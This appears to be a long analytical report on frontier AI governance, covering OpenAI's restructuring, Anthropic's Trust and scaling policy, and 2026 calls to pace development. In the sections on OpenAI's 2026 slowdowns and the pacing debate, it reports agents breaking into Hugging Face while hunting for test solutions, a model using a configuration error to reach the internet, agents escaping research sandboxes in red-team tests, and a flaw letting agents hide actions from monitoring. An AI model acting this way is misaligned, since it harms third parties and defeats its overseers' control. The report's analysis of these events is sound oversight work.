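The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can slow a developer down. The directors said they dismissed Altman because he had not been candid with them, and they didn't cite a dangerous model or an unsafe pace. They also explained so little that employees had almost nothing to weigh against their own interests. A board with a clear safety finding and a successor ready might have kept more of the staff. Still, later directors know that the board that dismissed Altman gave way within five days.

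### The conversion of 2025

By 2024 the structure was making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Investors who put in $6.6 billion that October could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, each opened a review. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions", but by then the company had agreed to keep the non-profit in control, after pressure from both attorneys general.

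OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. Investors' returns are no longer capped, whereas previously any return above the cap would have gone to the non-profit. If the company now gains $1 billion in value, the foundation's stake gains about $260 million. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported, so it needs a lot of revenue regardless of who controls it.

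The attorneys general attached conditions to the deal. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation "Class N" shares, with which it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the foundation's consent to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that carry a vote on directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation would keep this control even if it sold its whole 26% stake.

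On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance the two. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot serve as a company director.

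The agreement is fairly hard to escape but easier to weaken. Neither side can end it alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its own rights, and Bonta can charge it for the experts he hires to review the change. But the notice requirement does not give him a veto, and the foundation's board may decide to give up its Class N shares. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so in 2023, but it failed, which on balance supports Weissman's view.

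### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later sued, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity into a business. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the non-profit.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that she said substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot. Because the jurors found the claims late, they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the court has not ruled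 on that question.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. An appeal normally has to wait until the whole case is over, and his antitrust claims were still pending, so he asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that by mid-August she had not granted one and he had not filed an appeal. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. The antitrust claims are that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors, for example by restricting investors from backing OpenAI's rivals. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about them, given the "fierce competition" in AI.

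A separate antitrust case that Musk's companies brought against OpenAI in Texas goes to trial on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). Neither this case nor the remaining Californian claims will decide whether a donor can hold OpenAI to its founding purpose, so for now enforcing that purpose is mainly up to the attorneys general.

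### An exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its internal policy on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that reaches the "High" capability level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

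A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get a dangerous capability from a careless company, strict limits on it at OpenAI prevent little harm and may send customers to that company. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one in effect sets the standard for all of them. Suppose three companies have safeguards worth 8, 7 and 3 on some scale, and the first two allow themselves to drop to one point above the least careful. Both can then fall to 4. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

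The Charter covered the opposite case by promising that OpenAI would help a careful rival that was about to build AGI. Neither policy requires OpenAI to slow down when a careless rival is ahead, which is when competitive pressure is greatest.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Four slowdowns at OpenAI followed within three months of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI announced the first on 7 August, when it said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI To Slow Down Astra Model Release Over 'Critical' Cyber Capabilities* reports that the company suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. The Preparedness Framework requires extra protection at that level, so a written rule did have an effect. But the rule was the company's own policy and did not depend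 on the foundation's control. The July incident, which OpenAI had disclosed 17 days earlier, probably made managers more willing to apply it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

An incident clearly caused the second. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. According to Axios, Altman said the July break-in had forced the pause and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

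The third, in September, also followed an incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

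OpenAI did not need any outsider to agree that it was safe to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

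The fourth slowdown put revenue most directly at risk. On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. In NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", because OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was releasing models again by November, when GPT-6.2 had its weak debut.

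Outside pressure may have contributed to that decision. OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives met President Trump, and California had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident earlier in September. But California served its subpoena only on 1 October, the day training resumed (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued only in November. Neither the subpoena nor the lawsuit could have caused the earlier slowdowns, though OpenAI may have expected legal action.

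OpenAI has publicly attributed these decisions to incidents, test results and company policy. Outsiders can't tell whether the foundation's safety committee privately pressed for any of them. The slowdowns were also short. The two training pauses together lasted less than four weeks, whereas the milder common rule in Gan's model would add twelve months.

### Whether the foundation still constrains the company

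Critics can point to a long record of limits that OpenAI loosened. It removed its profit cap. In April 2026 it published new principles that leave out the promise to step aside for a safer project (Euronews, 2026). The agreement with California still requires the company to publish the Charter, so the promise formally survives, but it looks unlikely to affect a decision. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, a change that *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates to 2024. The filing did not change the legal mission in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation.

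The overlap between the two boards is a more serious problem. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, nine of the foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the company. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent director. If the foundation's board decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to overrule the company's board, so at least four would have to come from directors who sit on both. The review also accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams over roughly two years.

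California's lawsuit of 16 November names the foundation as well as the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little beyond public material, although the 2025 agreement provides for quarterly meetings and timely information. No court has tested these allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had investigated openly and that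 the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has. The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition laws that apply to any business, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against a developer with no foundation above it.

One argument that the structure still constrains OpenAI is that the company had to abandon its earlier plan. Without a charity to protect, the attorneys general would have had much weaker grounds for keeping investors from gaining full control. The safety committee also has the legal power to stop a release, and directors who use it can't be faulted for neglecting shareholders, because on safety they must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The foundation can also afford its own expertise. It is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167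 Billion* (2026), which relays *The New York Times*. But much of that wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so the foundation would have less to give away if the company slowed down.

The foundation has kept its powers, but there is no public record of it using them against the company's management. If the safety committee refused a release that management wanted, that would be clear evidence that the powers work. The committee might be in a stronger position to do this than the directors were in 2023, when nearly the whole staff sided with Altman and Microsoft was ready to hire them. In 2026, OpenAI employees were among those who petitioned for a slowdown, and the chief scientist has voiced similar worries. If the committee blocked a model for reasons that OpenAI's researchers shared, many of them might stay.

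## Anthropic: a public benefit corporation with a trust and a safety policy

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 legally controlled OpenAI but had no effective response when its staff threatened to leave. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, divides control differently. A trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of its directors, the founders hold most of the ordinary votes, and employees have a formal say on some matters. In 2023 Anthropic also promised to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind. It has since withdrawn much of that promise, though this autumn it delayed training its next model.

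### Who elects the directors

Anthropic picked the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms, may not have a financial stake in the company, and elect their own successors after consulting it. Anthropic intends the Trust to have five members with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health.

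At first, the Trust could elect one of five directors. Its share grew in stages, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority. The Trust can also remove the directors it elects. It cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and would have to elect directors willing to do so. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, it also cannot halt the release of a model.

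Anthropic now has five classes of shares, which separate votes from profits:

| Class | Main holders | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | The founders, through a single share | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |
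| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. While all seven remain, any four can therefore outvote every public investor on general matters, including the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose.

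Whether the Trust can restrain the founders depends on who can take away its powers. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that this threshold would rise as the Trust gained power. It called this a failsafe for an untested arrangement. Critics complained that Anthropic had not published the threshold and that outsiders therefore couldn't tell how secure the Trust was. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust.

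This gives legal form to the power that OpenAI's employees used informally in 2023. If Anthropic's trustees tried to replace Amodei over a safety dispute, they would need to persuade enough of the staff or the founders that they were right. That could be healthy, since many employees joined because they worry about AI. Employees' special votes are also almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes have given up the most personal gain, though they may still want their charities to receive valuable shares.

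Outside investors have therefore lost most of their power to weaken the Trust, while insiders have kept theirs. No attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the one California's attorney general has with OpenAI. The Trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's management. It looks to thezvi like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and he expects it to run the company only once enough founders have left.

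When most of the founders have gone and their special share has expired, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of seats up for election each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* This would slow a hostile takeover of the board. For now, because the Trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on its nominating committee.

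### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The public offering raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each. The founders sold 23.6 million of those shares, so before fees they received just under $2 billion and the company received about $79.4 billion. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, for a total of $107.3 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

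The public offering could grow to $93.5 billion if the underwriters use their full option to buy more shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Whether it is the largest ever depends on that option. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion in June, and its total reached $85.7 billion after its underwriters bought extra shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*.

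The new shareholders have little formal power over how fast Anthropic develops AI. They paid more than the $70–78 Anthropic had first proposed, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for a company that must weigh humanity's interests against theirs. The shareholders may have thought the public-benefit duty would cost them little, or that the company would grow fast enough to make up for it.

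Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it listed, and the listing did not change its directors' basic duty to balance profit against its mission. But it made that duty much easier for shareholders to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation need at least 2% of its shares to sue over how its directors strike that balance. Shareholders of a listed one need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, the threshold fell from roughly $30 billion of stock to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares.

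A fund that worries about AI risk could now afford to sue, but so could one that thinks Anthropic is too cautious. Either would find it hard to win, because directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, free of personal interest and one that at least some people of sound judgment would approve. People who own no shares cannot sue under this law, even if an unsafe model would harm them.

Disclosure has changed more than either control or duties. Anthropic must now publish audited annual accounts, quarterly results and the main risks to its business, and investors can sue over false statements in its prospectus. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. It also disclosed that it had put off training a new model. Amodei described the delay in an essay more than a month later. Securities law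 is meant to protect investors, but here it also gave the public some evidence about the pace of development.

Anthropic faces pressure to raise revenue no matter who holds the votes. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. With the proceeds of the listing, that would cover only about a quarter of its roughly $900 billion in computing commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. Google has no ordinary vote, but it can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), which could make a slowdown expensive for Anthropic even if Google can't elect a director.

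### From a promise to pause to a promise to use a lead

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The more harm a model could do, the stronger the protection it needed against theft and misuse. If Anthropic became able to build models faster than it could meet those standards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The only stated exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

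Anthropic loosened the policy several times. In October 2024 it added a clause under which it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI adopted a similar exception six months later. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first applied the third safety level to a model, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude some attacks by insiders.

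Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the general promise to pause with a conditional one. Anthropic now promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a significant lead over its competitors. The delay can end when the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or when it loses its lead. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead but needs five months to protect a model properly. Under the 2023 policy, it would have had to wait five months. Under version 3.0, it could resume after two months, before the protection was finished.

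Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that it made little sense to bind only Anthropic while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest security without help from governments. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

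Chris Painter of METR thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He welcomed the greater openness but worried that without a fixed point at which to stop, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, and Gan's finding that a lab loses by slowing down alone supports it. But rivals were also racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic was then far from having to act on it, and withdrew it as that point approached.

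The new wording resembles a strategy that can work in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm with a small lead waits at the safety threshold for its rival to catch up. That firm knows the size of its lead and where the threshold lies, whereas Anthropic has to estimate both. Anthropic also has an interest in concluding that its lead is small. Its board can revise the policy again after consulting the Trust, whose consent it doesn't need. Even a law that makes developers publish a safety framework may not bind Anthropic to this policy because, as thezvi points out, the company wrote a separate framework to comply with California's statute.

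The policy has already faced a serious test. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Earlier versions of the policy required the company to stop if it crossed such a threshold without the matching safeguards, but the outcome now depends mostly on what the company chooses to do.

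### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

Anthropic had already stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one of the incidents, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay he described on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he presents the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards the law he wants Congress to pass.

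Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and safeguards work, on top of dozens it had moved in recent months. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that they came from the teams that do pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). The group is about 2% of Anthropic's workforce but includes several of its most senior leaders in capability research.

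The delay did not affect the models Anthropic already sells. As described, it covered only pretraining, so the company could keep improving existing models through later stages of training. Anthropic separately held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse-detection tools improve, and some launches came later than planned. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, ten days before its listing.

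Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Gan's formula, a lab that fell six weeks behind two rivals it had been level with would see its chance of winning the commercial prize drop from 33% to about 31%. That is a real sacrifice for a company worth well over a trillion dollars. Anthropic seems to have given up more earlier in the year. By Amodei's account, it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months.

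Outsiders can do little to verify the six-week pause. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company might just be between two training runs and using its computers for something else. Another replied that someone would probably expose a fake pause. The prospectus, which reports a delay of more than a month, is better evidence than either comment because Anthropic could face lawsuits if that report was false. METR, which agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, could provide stronger evidence by confirming when pretraining starts and how the company uses its computers until then.

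To address recursive self-improvement, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference between Anthropic's wait and the one he wants in law to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals.

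Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given. In an invented example, the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as unaided work and the new one makes it twice as fast. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would take 12.6 days with the new one, so they lose 1.4 days. If the old model instead doubled their speed and the new one multiplied it by ten, they would lose 11.2 of the 14 days.

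The rule therefore slows development little while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and most when self-improvement is speeding up. That is sensible for a safety rule, but it also means the company's reason to abandon the rule is strongest when the rule has the most effect. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and better ways to control a model can also make it a more useful researcher. An evaluator would need to see what the model had worked on during the two weeks, as well as when they ended.

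### Whether good practice spreads

Amodei's case for building frontier AI rests on a "Race to the Top". He argues that a company that behaves responsibly attracts better staff and sometimes customers and good publicity, so its competitors copy it, and that it can also publish safety methods for them to use. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in it. In the two-player game, this is a reward for good behaviour from employees and customers instead of a government.

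Safety policies spread after Anthropic published its first. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, when sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish something similar. But the British government had been asking developers for such policies since before its November 2023 summit, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason. Companies could also copy the weaker parts of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI added an exception for when rivals are careless after Anthropic did, though no public evidence shows that one led to the other.

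Technical methods have spread more easily. In October 2023 Anthropic published work on sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into patterns that people can sometimes recognise. Other researchers were developing the same idea, and in 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied it to their own models. A company doesn't lose customers by studying how its model works, and it may learn how to improve the model.

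The use of embedded evaluators spread fastest, within weeks. After Amodei proposed them in an essay in September 2026, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence soon recommended similar steps for the whole industry. However, thezvi thinks the companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

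Holding back models has spread much less. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November started one anyway. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but attributed the decision to its own tests rather than to Anthropic's example. It is too early to say whether anyone will copy the 14-day wait. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei announced the wait, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

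Legal structures have a mixed record. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025 under pressure from investors and attorneys general. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024. No other frontier developer has set up anything like Anthropic's Trust.

Practices that require little of a company, or that help its own engineers, have spread further than those that delay a product. We would expect this from the two-player game if the reward for good behaviour is small. Customers seem to provide little reward. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and thezvi thinks this was probably because people disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Recruits may matter more, but thezvi suspects that some of them praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to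 other candidates.

### Whether joining the race makes it faster

Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that to lead by example, Anthropic has to build some of the most capable AI in the world, which pushes its competitors to build theirs faster. It therefore starts two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the first race is worth the second. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

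Amodei's essay concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. But he argues that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. He also thinks it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development altogether, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

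Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much good an extra competitor would have to do to offset the risk it adds. In the model, a third racing lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If Anthropic were that lab, its influence on the others would have to cut the cumulative hazard by nearly half to bring the risk back to 53%. The practices that have spread so far seem unlikely to have had that large an effect. But the comparison assumes that without Anthropic there would be one fewer serious competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and if they had stayed, they might have helped it pull further ahead or made it more careful.

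The reply about authoritarian states is a stronger argument for having a capable developer in a democracy than for adding another. Anthropic could also answer part of Mowshowitz's objection by staying slightly behind the leader, which by Amodei's account would preserve some of its influence, but this would be hard with so much computing to pay for.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to notice in time, or to follow through if it did. Anthropic could make the promise more convincing by stating in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop, and by giving the Trust, rather than its managers, the power to decide when that evidence exists.

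## The companies' calls to slow down together and the White House Accord

If competition keeps any developer from slowing down alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. People inside and outside the industry have called for this since 2023. So far, two companies have given outside evaluators access and six have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, but no developer has agreed to limit how fast it develops AI.

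### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

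No leading developer announced a pause. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so the letter probably wasn't the reason. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which was the kind of training the signatories had wanted to stop. When it released the model in December, it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, but these were weaker than GPT-4, so the pause would have allowed them. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

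Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the 2023 letter did propose a use for the six months. Labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Developers began to agree on something similar only in autumn 2026, when far more capable models were already in use. Amodei may be right that alignment researchers would have learned little from the models of 2023, but training auditors and agreeing on common standards also take time, and that work could have started then.

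### Employees ask for brakes

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for much less. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling how fast AI automates its own development, but they did not call for a pause. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and argued that no tools yet existed for slowing down together.

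More than 1,200 people signed, many of them senior, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They included Amodei and four of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, the latter its chief research officer; the chief scientist of Meta AI; and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Many of the signatories ran the research they wanted to be able to slow, whereas most signatories in 2023 had been asking other people to stop.

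They did not agree on how to do it. In comments on the letter's website, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take, and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

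The word "pacing" has more than one meaning. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, it means controlling when anyone in a country, or in the world, develops AI above a certain level of capability. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds the term vague and proposes a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and at what point. A company that passed that point would have an incentive to move staff and computing power from that research to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer.

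Under IFP's version, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation would otherwise make AI improve at ten times the present rate, and the rule reduced this to three times. That would satisfy someone who signed the letter to prevent a sudden leap, but not someone who already finds today's pace too fast.

### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter and wrote that developers must actually slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that more capable agents might repeat the Hugging Face attack. By OpenAI's account, models it was testing on hacking exercises had broken into Hugging Face in search of the solutions. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar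 swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The time frame is Amodei's estimate, and the evidence for the speed-up was mixed when he wrote. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests showed a steeper trend beginning with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no acceleration as of August. In November, METR found a speed-up at Anthropic, which strengthened his case, at least for his own company.

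His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each developer would give embedded evaluators continuing access to its systems. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law impedes such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

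*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published the essay on the morning of Saturday 12 September and that three rivals had endorsed it by the evening. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

Only Altman's reply included a specific promise, that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might prevent misuse by customers, but it would also hide more of what a lab has built from its rivals, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model such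 secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have made the most progress on admitting outside evaluators, because each can do so without waiting for its rivals. On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

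These terms followed some hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

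OpenAI followed a month later with pilots involving four organisations, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November. The main arrangements at the two companies are:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access, who publish without needing approval |
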